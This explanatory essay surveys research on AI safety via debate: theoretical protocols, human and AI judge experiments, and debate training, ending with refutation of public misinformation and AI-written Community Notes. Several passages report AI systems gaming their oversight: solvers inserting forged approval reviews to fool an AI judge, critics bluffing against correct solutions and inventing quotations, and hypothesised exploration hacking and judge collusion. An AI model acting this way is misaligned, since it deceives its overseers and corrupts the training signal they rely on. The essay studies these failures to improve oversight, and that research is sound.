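For example, suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion when in fact most don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he catches her about a quarter of the time, and if he checks ten, about 95% of the time. He doesn't need to know which papers she is wrong about. If the argument has three levels with 99 parts at each, and ρ is 4 throughout, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 64. If he picked at random from all the parts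 instead, his chance might be only 1 in 970,299.

This protocol works on each individual question, not just on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. For the argument about 50 papers out of 99, someone therefore has to check roughly as many papers as Alice cites. Better rules alone can't solve the problem of delicate arguments.

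### How much the judge has to read

The human judge's time is a separate concern. She needs to read very little, such as 23 bits for a million logic gates in the earlier example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that she can't manage with much less. Each bit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 10 bits can only reach about 1,000 different places. If the answer depends on all million bits of a question, she has to read about 20. Letting her choose at random which bits to read doesn't help much.

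These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge can read so little because Bob always shows her where the mistake is. If Alice uses an obfuscated argument and Bob can't find the mistake, the judge won't know where to look.

### What the proofs leave out

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a company that trains an AI agent by debate and then has it do research in an isolated datacentre. To make its safety case, the company would have to show that the agent has learned to debate about as well as possible, that debating well means giving mostly correct answers, that continued training keeps the agent accurate while it works, and that its remaining mistakes can't add up to serious harm. Better debate protocols mainly help with the second of these.

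An agent might avoid learning to debate well. For example, it could never try a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces that argument. The researchers call this exploration hacking. They have ideas for detecting it but don't yet know how to rule it out.

The sketch predates the publication of prover-estimator debate and assumes that the method would avoid obfuscated arguments. It leaves a placeholder for evidence that small errors in the parts of an argument don't change its conclusion. Even the corrected theorem doesn't provide that evidence, because it assumes this stability and can't show how many real questions have stable arguments.

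A liar can also mislead without hiding a false step. She might use a word in different senses in different claims, so that every claim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge who sees only the last claim won't notice. The OpenAI team's method of questioning copies of a debater can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. The researchers hope someone will combine the two methods.

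The proofs also assume that the human judgment at the end of the debate is correct. Random mistakes should average out during training, but consistent ones won't, because a liar can steer the debate towards them, as with the judge who thinks that 91 is prime. In the sketch, an AI model imitates the human judges, so the developer would also have to show that the model imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the agent. The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest things to get.

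## Whether judges side with the truthful debater

The proofs about AI debate assume that the judge can correctly answer one small question at the end, but in most experiments the judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can check whether the true side wins more than half the time, whether the judge is more accurate after the debate than before, and whether two advocates help the judge more than one does. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether truth wins eventually.

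### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

The early experiments mostly used hard questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. Results were better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported in 2023 that judges in this setup were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where they hear from only one advocate. In the 2024 experiments of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which also hid the text, human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

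*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence helps a judge who has never seen the text. The early results therefore support the claim that rival advocates bring out facts, but they are weaker evidence on whether a judge who already has the facts can recognise the better argument.

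### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues used two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The debaters had no hidden text to draw on, but they knew more than most people about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned them.

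The researchers ran five versions of the experiment with 507 people. In the main version, 92 people read a debate and answered the same question before and after it. Another 80 questioned a lone advocate instead.

| | Debate | Lone advocate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 | 41 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 | 39 |

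A lone advocate changed more minds than a debate did, but was about as likely to lead people away from the right answer as toward it. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong corrected themselves, and only 11% of those who had been right abandoned their answer. After a session with a lone advocate, the figures were 41% and 44%.

The people who read debates started with more wrong answers, so they had more room to improve. But if the debates had only made them unsure, they would have changed right and wrong answers at similar rates.

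This is good evidence that debate made people more accurate than before. The evidence that the true side wins more than half the time is weaker. It won 53 of 92 verdicts, and with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The final scores also don't show that debate beats a lone advocate (consultancy), because two groups of this size could easily differ by nine percentage points by chance. The evidence for debate over consultancy comes from how people changed their minds.

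Debate most helped people who began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, though many remained wrong. Among people who began with a true belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. The lone advocate raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 without making them more accurate, while debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

In another version, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, the question might be whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 51% before the debate and 58% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

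The researchers also sorted people who had judged the same debate into groups of three and counted the majority's verdict. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% after. Letting people discuss a debate for a few minutes after reading it did not improve accuracy (63% before the discussion and 62% after). Discussion helped a great deal in the card experiments because a member who saw the answer could prove it to the others, but nobody in these groups could prove what American aviation policy had been fifty years earlier.

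One limitation is that the researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate with 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. In other sessions the judge heard from only one copy.

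Debate raised accuracy by seven percentage points in both groups, from 64% to 71% among people who accepted the consensus and from 62% to 69% among sceptics. Consultancy, with its lone advocate, lowered accuracy from 63% to 56% in people who accepted the consensus but raised it from 59% to 64% in sceptics. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15 points among people who accepted the consensus but only 5 among sceptics, a lead small enough to be chance.

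The better-informed group was easier to mislead, which is possible because a sound general view doesn't settle every specific claim. For example, someone who rightly thinks that masks work may still wrongly doubt that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

In the detailed results, judges ended up agreeing with a lone advocate in 183 of the 218 sessions in which it argued for the truth (84%) and in 144 of the 230 in which it argued for a falsehood (63%). Truth therefore had a substantial advantage, about 21 percentage points, even without an opponent. The judges nevertheless became no more accurate, because they heard the false side in about half of the sessions and usually believed it.

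The truthful side won 70% of the debates. Facing an opponent therefore lowered an honest advocate's success rate by 14 percentage points and a dishonest one's by 33. This is close to what Mill and Milton expected of open argument. But the result comes from one model arguing about one subject, and that model, GPT-4o, is much weaker than the best current systems.

### Scoring a method by how far it favours truth

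Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turn this kind of comparison into a general measure, which they call the agent score difference. An AI system argues for the true answer and, separately, for the false one. The judge says how likely she thinks each answer is after hearing the case for it. The score is

log(*p*) − log(*q*),

where *p* is the probability she gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and *q* is the probability she gives the false answer when the system argues for that. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means that the system does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

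The win rates in the Covid experiment can serve as rough estimates of these probabilities. The lone advocate's 84% and 63% also give a score of about 0.29, while debate's 70% and 30% give 0.85.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge can be very accurate by letting an AI system choose its own answer and always believing it. When the researchers tried this on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But the judge's accuracy then depends entirely on the system's honesty. She would be equally convinced if it lied, so she scores zero on the measure they propose.

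Their measure can also compare debate with methods other than consultancy. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, the judge was a weak model, GPT-4o mini, and some of the systems arguing had a calculator. Debate scored highest. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the AI. A single argument that the judge couldn't reply to did better than consultancy, but no better than ignoring the AI. Letting the judge question a lone advocate seems to have given the advocate more chances to mislead this judge.

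When identical systems debate, speaking at the same time, the measure reflects how strongly the judge favours the true answer, so it bears on whether the true side wins. When methods are compared, it bears on whether two advocates are better than one. In both cases it depends on how well a model lies when an experimenter tells it to, and a system with its own reasons for deceiving the judge might lie better.

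### Rhetoric

Debaters can also gain votes for reasons unrelated to being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by having 369 people judge AI debates about short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts, and the judges hadn't read the stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy or an appeal to people's tendency to stick with a first impression.

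The devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. An honest debater that would otherwise win 50 of 100 debates would win about 59 if it used a device and about 41 if its opponent used one. The four devices had similar effects, between 7 and 11 points, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any single one.

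The experiment used only four stories, so the result may depend on their peculiarities. The researchers' selection of debates probably also inflated it. They showed people a debate only if the device had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and moved none away. The estimate of 8.6 points therefore applies to devices that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a debater's first attempt would probably achieve less. But an AI system that could test its arguments on a copy of the judge might make the same selection.

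These devices are symmetric weapons in Scott Alexander's sense, because they help liars and honest debaters alike. Their effects may cancel out when both sides use them, but Liu and colleagues gave a device to only one side at a time. The devices harm truth most if honest debaters are more reluctant than liars to use them.

Truth had little advantage in this experiment. People picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, or about half the time overall. The task was hard because the innocent suspect was the person readers of the story most often wrongly thought guilty.

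The large gap between 63% and 41% may come from differences between the stories rather than an advantage for the first speaker. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story, so the first pair may have been easier. Earlier experiments with AI judges found an advantage for the second speaker.

People who correctly identified which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% of people identified it. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. People who look for physical evidence may simply be more careful readers, so telling a judge to look for it might not help as much as these figures suggest.

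### When a critic helps an AI judge

A developer who wants to supervise millions of answers can't have a person judge them all, so the judge will often be a weaker AI model. Elasky and colleagues tested this setup on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. The experiment tests whether a judge does better with a critic than with only one system defending its own answer. It doesn't test whether truth beats falsehood in a contest between fixed sides, because the critic was free to agree with the solution.

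In the three pairs where the critic helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score averages how well the judge recognises right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated these pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In one of the pairs that gained nothing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's claims when it should have tested them. Since the researchers worked out these conditions from the same five pairs, the conditions need testing on others.

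Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds changed no more than 6% of verdicts in the pairs where the critic helped. Using only one message costs developers less, but it departs from the theory of AI debate, in which each reply takes the judge deeper into the disputed point. Programming problems may not need those further replies, because a judge can work through a counterexample as soon as the critic supplies one.

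The critics in this experiment were also trying to be right. In the three successful pairs, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so the judge did about as well as it would have by adopting the critic's opinion. Like the judge who believes everything, a judge who had learned to rely on an honest critic might do badly with a dishonest one, although judges who check each claim should be safer.

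Other evidence explains why a critic is useful mainly for rejecting wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer, and with no opponent arguing against it. On average, the judges rejected 42% of wrong answers without an explanation and 30% with a plain one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 13% instead of 23%. The explanation made the judges more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

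A lone advocate seems to weaken most AI judges by giving reasons, even when it isn't trying to manipulate them. Two of the 14 judges did not follow this pattern, and one, GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when it saw explanations. Deliberately persuasive arguments, based on 41 techniques, had about the same average effect as ordinary explanations.

### Why people gained more than AI judges

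In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate and GPT-5.2 more accurate, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Three small open-source models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%.

The most likely explanation for the larger models' results is that they already knew most of the answers. Suppose a judge starts with 85 right answers out of 100, and debate affects it as it affected people, correcting 35% of its wrong answers and spoiling 11% of its right ones. It gains 5 right answers and loses 9, which leaves it with 81. With the same rates, a judge who starts with 41 right answers ends up with 57. Debate at these rates helps judges who start with fewer than about 76 right answers and harms those who start with more.

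This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 started at 85% and still improved, while Gemma-3-4B started lower and got much worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge, since a judge can't evaluate the arguments of debaters who are too strong and has nothing to learn from those who are too weak. But people presumably lag furthest behind the debaters on these subjects, and they still benefited. The researchers didn't deliberately vary the gap, so the idea remains tentative.

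The researchers told some AI judges to hold a false belief, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to follow the argument. Some models did overcome theirs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20%.

In debates about Covid claims, GPT-4o judged as accurately as people did, at about 70%. When the researchers told it to imitate the age, politics and beliefs of the human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. So a result for one AI judge is a poor guide to another, or even to the same model with different instructions.

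### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three or seven AI judges, which read a debate and then discussed it. Some panels consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave some copies a true belief about the topic and the others a false one.

In these like-minded panels, an outnumbered judge gave way more often when right than when wrong. The rates were 26% and 18% in panels of three, and 17% and 9% in panels of seven. This happened even though the judges who were right had reported slightly more confidence. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant in a separate analysis that controlled for confidence.

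A study of judge panels mainly found that judges tend to follow the majority. In half of the panels, the researchers had given most judges the false belief, so following the majority often led judges to the wrong answer. Requiring a unanimous verdict made things worse. In panels where most judges had started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82% during the discussion. Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is weak, because a judge in a panel, unlike a debater, wins nothing by exposing the others' mistakes.

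In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Among outnumbered judges, 28% of those who were wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who were right. These judges had also been given different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so the improvement may not come from mixing the models. Making a panel larger didn't reliably help. Seven copies of one model make mostly the same mistakes, so a liar who can fool one of them can probably fool the rest.

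## Whether training AI systems to win debates makes them truthful

Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate, hoping that systems rewarded for winning would learn to argue honestly. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks and its developers adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more common. Most debate experiments have used debaters not trained to win.

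Even if true answers tend to win single debates, training a model to win debates won't necessarily make it truthful, because training changes how it argues. Suppose true answers win 70% of debates and false ones 30%, but any answer wins 95% of the time if the debater adds a forged note saying the judge has already approved it. If the model does this once in 500 debates, the averages hardly change. But training will make the forgery more common, and once the model always forges the note, training no longer rewards right answers over wrong ones. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

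### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge does the scoring. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics problems. As the solver, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short objection. A smaller Gemini model then judged whether the solver's final answer was right.

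The judge stayed the same throughout training. On its own it solved about 67% of the test problems, and the solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In debate training, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one solver with the judge and no critic, and another by checking its answers directly against the key.

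Without a critic, the solver's scores kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, as measured by a statistic that gives no credit for approving everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves them all is correct 70% of the time but scores zero on this statistic.

One of the solver's tricks was to include a made-up review approving its solution. In a sample problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver wrongly assumed that the last letter would always come first after lunch and answered 128 instead of 704. It then added a passage in which the judge and an imaginary critic checked the solution and approved it, and the real judge ruled in its favour. Text of this kind appeared in about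 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off at its peak instead of falling. The peak was about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with direct checking, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to a fallible judge. That two-point gain is less certain than it looks, because the researchers pooled only four runs with a critic and three without, and counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence, which they admit makes their statistics overconfident. The stability probably matters more than the gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

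Tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver trained with direct checking did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the solver trained with the judge and no critic. The researchers suggest that a solver can exploit a weakness in the judge on every question, while a mathematical method helps with only some.

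### When the critic could write at length

In all these debates, the critic could write at most 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

The collapse occurs because objections can remove the solver's incentive to be right. If the judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, being right raises the solver's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so training favours whatever makes it right. If a long objection cuts both approval rates to 2%, being right adds nothing, and the critic is rewarded as much for attacking a right answer as for attacking a wrong one.

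An objection to a right answer is itself a false claim and takes little effort to invent, although Brandolini's law might suggest that the critic has the harder job. The critic also has the advantage of going second. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that it can tailor its attack to the solution it has read, whereas the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless the designers restrict the players. This supports the view that the rules decide the outcome, since a 150-word limit was enough to change which behaviour won. But some real errors take more words than that to explain, and the limit didn't make the critic honest. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, and it would quibble over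 the wording of the problem. Even in runs where the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them, as did a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solver.

Instructions also had little lasting effect on the solver, though there the result was better. The researchers told some solvers to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training these solvers followed the instruction, though one revealed it by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. By the end they ignored it and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is some evidence that truth has an advantage that survives training, but a system that lies because it was told to may be easier to correct through training than one that has learned to deceive to further its own goals.

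The truth seemed to help the critic less. In another test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solver was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. It could apparently recognise the truth but struggled to convince the judge, whose verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

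### Letting the solver reply

In the main experiment, the solver could not reply to the critic. To test whether a reply would help, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Under this judge, the solver was most accurate when it could reply, less accurate with a critic but no reply, and least accurate with no critic. A solver trained under the weakened judge with a reply was almost as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a reply. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, replying did not help.

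The extra round did not make the debaters behave better. Under the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the reply, so two unreliable debaters can inform a judge better than one alone.

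The critic may also have to improve along with the solver. In preliminary runs, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without a critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise using a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had a model write many solutions to each problem and selected those the judge liked best, then did the same with critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, and selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

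The two results may be compatible. Selection can only find arguments the model already produces, whereas training can teach it new ones, and a critic that never changes may not keep up with a solver that is still learning. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiments and doesn't regard the matter as settled.

### Why another team's critics fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on easier mathematics problems, and their results look worse for debate. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In the longer debates, where the critic had the last word, it learned to praise a solution and then attack it in the final turn.

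The solver improved while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that after the critic learns to bluff, it approves only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 70 of every 100 answers are right, the share of its verdicts that are correct falls from 81% to 41%. But the solver is still twice as likely to win with a right answer as with a wrong one, so training still rewards it for being right, even though the judge's verdicts are now unreliable.

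Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the models' starting abilities. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, so the team held it back by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model at Google DeepMind had harder problems and still had to learn both how to solve them and how to criticise solutions. Other differences may matter as much. Wells and colleagues used a smaller judge in some runs, let the critic write several hundred words and, in the longer debates, gave it the last word. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these was decisive. Critics fooled the judge in both, although those at Google DeepMind did so only until the researchers limited the length of their criticisms.

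### Training debaters with assigned sides

The earliest success in training debaters was more modest. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a small Llama model debate multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read, with one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers trained it to favour those that made the judge, a version of GPT-4, more confident in that side.

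The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, but did not improve when the researchers trained a lone advocate instead. After training, the debaters quoted the story almost twice as much, whereas the lone advocates seemed to quote it less and repeated themselves more.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried to work out why debate helped. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing a lone advocate, 75% after reading side-by-side speeches by two lone advocates who hadn't seen each other's, and 77% after a debate. Its verdicts were as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing both cases, and refuting lies seems to have contributed little.

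Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried showing the judge two solutions by the same solver and asking which was better, but the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than before. One likely reason is that both solutions could be wrong, whereas in the story experiment one side was always right.

The story experiment can't show that training makes a model truthful, because the model never chose which answer to defend. It practised arguing for wrong answers as often as for right ones, and the judge became better at telling them apart. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, the solver chose its answer, so a rise in accuracy meant it gave more right answers.

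### What a checkable answer can show

Mill thought mathematics could do without opponents, yet a critic helped there because the judge was weaker than the solver. Mathematics is also a good place to detect reward hacking, because an answer key shows when the judge's verdict is wrong. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a few mistakes by the judge can lead to a large error in what a system learns. They also find cases in which an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

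Scoring against an answer key only checks the final answer, however, so a solver that gets there by bad reasoning still counts as correct. It also doesn't show how much the judge could work out for itself. In one debate about logarithms, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. A judge can't do this with a question such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect on such subjects, which are the ones where people most need help.

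Accuracy at mathematics is also not the same as truthfulness. The model that became a better solver also practised bluffing, because it played the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable if the model bluffs only when it plays the critic. Kenton and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether debate training makes a model less deceptive in general.

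Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying questions without an answer key by training small models and having a more powerful judge, which takes no part in the training, estimate the truth. This would catch only the tricks that don't also fool the more powerful judge, but the story experiment gives some reason to think it would catch many. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to a different AI judge, the debaters that had won most often with the original judge also won most often with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for lone advocates was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge that trained them.

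## Refuting falsehoods in public: cost, reach and effect

The judges in the debate experiments read both sides because the researchers asked them to, but nobody arranges this for the public. For a public refutation to work, someone has to find the time to make it, it has to reach the people who heard the false claim, and it has to change their minds. Researchers have measured each of these steps.

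### What it costs to answer a claim

Brandolini's law compares the effort of making one false claim with the effort of refuting it, and ignores how often people repeat the claim or reuse the refutation. Suppose a false claim takes five minutes to write and five hours to refute. The refuter spends 60 times as long as the person who made the claim. But if 300 people each spend five minutes making the same claim, they spend 25 hours in total. If one refutation answers them all, the refuter spends a fifth as long as they do.

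In general, if a claim takes effort *c* to make each time and *r* to refute, and one refutation answers *n* appearances of it, the refuter's effort is *r*/(*nc*) times the other side's. In the example, she does less work than her opponents once the claim has appeared more than 60 times.

That calculation understates the refuter's disadvantage, because repeating a claim usually takes less time than inventing it. If one person writes the post in five minutes and others share it 300 times, taking five seconds each time, they spend half an hour in total, and she again spends ten times as long. Her supporters may also have to post a link to her answer under each copy. At 30 seconds a link, that adds two and a half hours and raises the ratio to 15 to 1.

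If *s* is the cost of repeating the claim once and *d* the cost of delivering the refutation once, the ratio becomes

(*r* + *nd*)/(*c* + *ns*),

which approaches *d*/*s* as the claim spreads. In the example that is 6 to 1. So for a very popular falsehood, the five hours of research hardly matter, and the refuter's main problem is that passing on the answer takes longer than passing on the claim. A website that automatically displayed the refutation beside every copy would remove most of that problem.

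### How long checking takes

Naeemul Hassan, Bill Adair (founder of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact) and colleagues reported in 2015 that a journalist needs about a day to research and write a typical fact-check. In 2016 Chengcheng Shao and colleagues found that fact-checks on Twitter typically lagged behind the misinformation by 10 to 20 hours.

X (formerly Twitter) displays refutations alongside the claims themselves through its Community Notes system. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm shows a note under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful.

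Community Notes take time to appear. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. A minority of very late notes probably inflates that figure, since a review of the system's first four years, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), puts the delay at 15 hours. Even after 15 hours, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

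A note reduces sharing once it appears. In one study, reposts fell by 46%. Suppose a misleading post would reach 100,000 people without a note, and a note appears after 80,000 have seen it. If the note cuts the remaining spread by 46%, about 9,000 fewer people see the post, or 9% of the total. The 80,000 who saw it earlier may never see the note.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. X displayed only 10.0% of them, and nearly a third of those later disappeared when their ratings changed. The 10.0% figure understates how often X displays refutations, because many contributors write notes arguing that a post needs no correction, and X never displays those. The requirement for agreement also keeps out bad notes. Medical researchers who examined a sample of displayed notes about Covid vaccines judged 97% entirely accurate.

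For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median delay of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reach a verdict. Writing notes faster could shorten only the first delay.

### What AI has changed

X began to accept notes written by AI systems in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, which they built and run for SpaceXAI. It works as follows:

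1. It collects posts that users have flagged or questioned, and predicts which are likely to earn a displayed note.
2. It researches each post on the web and drafts several notes, or declines if the post isn't misleading.
3. Other AI models reject drafts that seem unhelpful or badly sourced.
4. The system submits the best draft for people to rate, and deletes it if the early ratings are poor.

In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. X displayed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

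Miller and colleagues regard the AI notes as an addition to human work, because 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note by a person. The large increase in displayed notes suggests that the AI has mostly added refutations that nobody would otherwise have written, although some volunteers may have decided not to write a note after seeing the AI's.

In an independent test, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average. Among centrists, the AI notes scored about ten percentage points higher. The lead was clear for posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

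Although their AI notes were better written, X displayed only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so two thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings.

AI has therefore made refutations much easier to write, but people still have to judge them. X effectively requires at least ten ratings before it displays a note, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. Miller and colleagues designed their system to use less of raters' time, and it used only 22% of all ratings. If AI systems also rated the notes, the process could be much faster, but readers would have to trust the AI's judgement instead of agreement between people who usually disagree.

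The same technology makes false claims cheaper to write, and a liar doesn't have to wait for ten strangers to approve them.

### Whether false stories travel further

The most cited evidence on reach comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced how stories rated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The data contained about 126,000 cascades, or chains of retweets that start from a single tweet.

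True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, even after the researchers accounted for the poster's follower count and activity.

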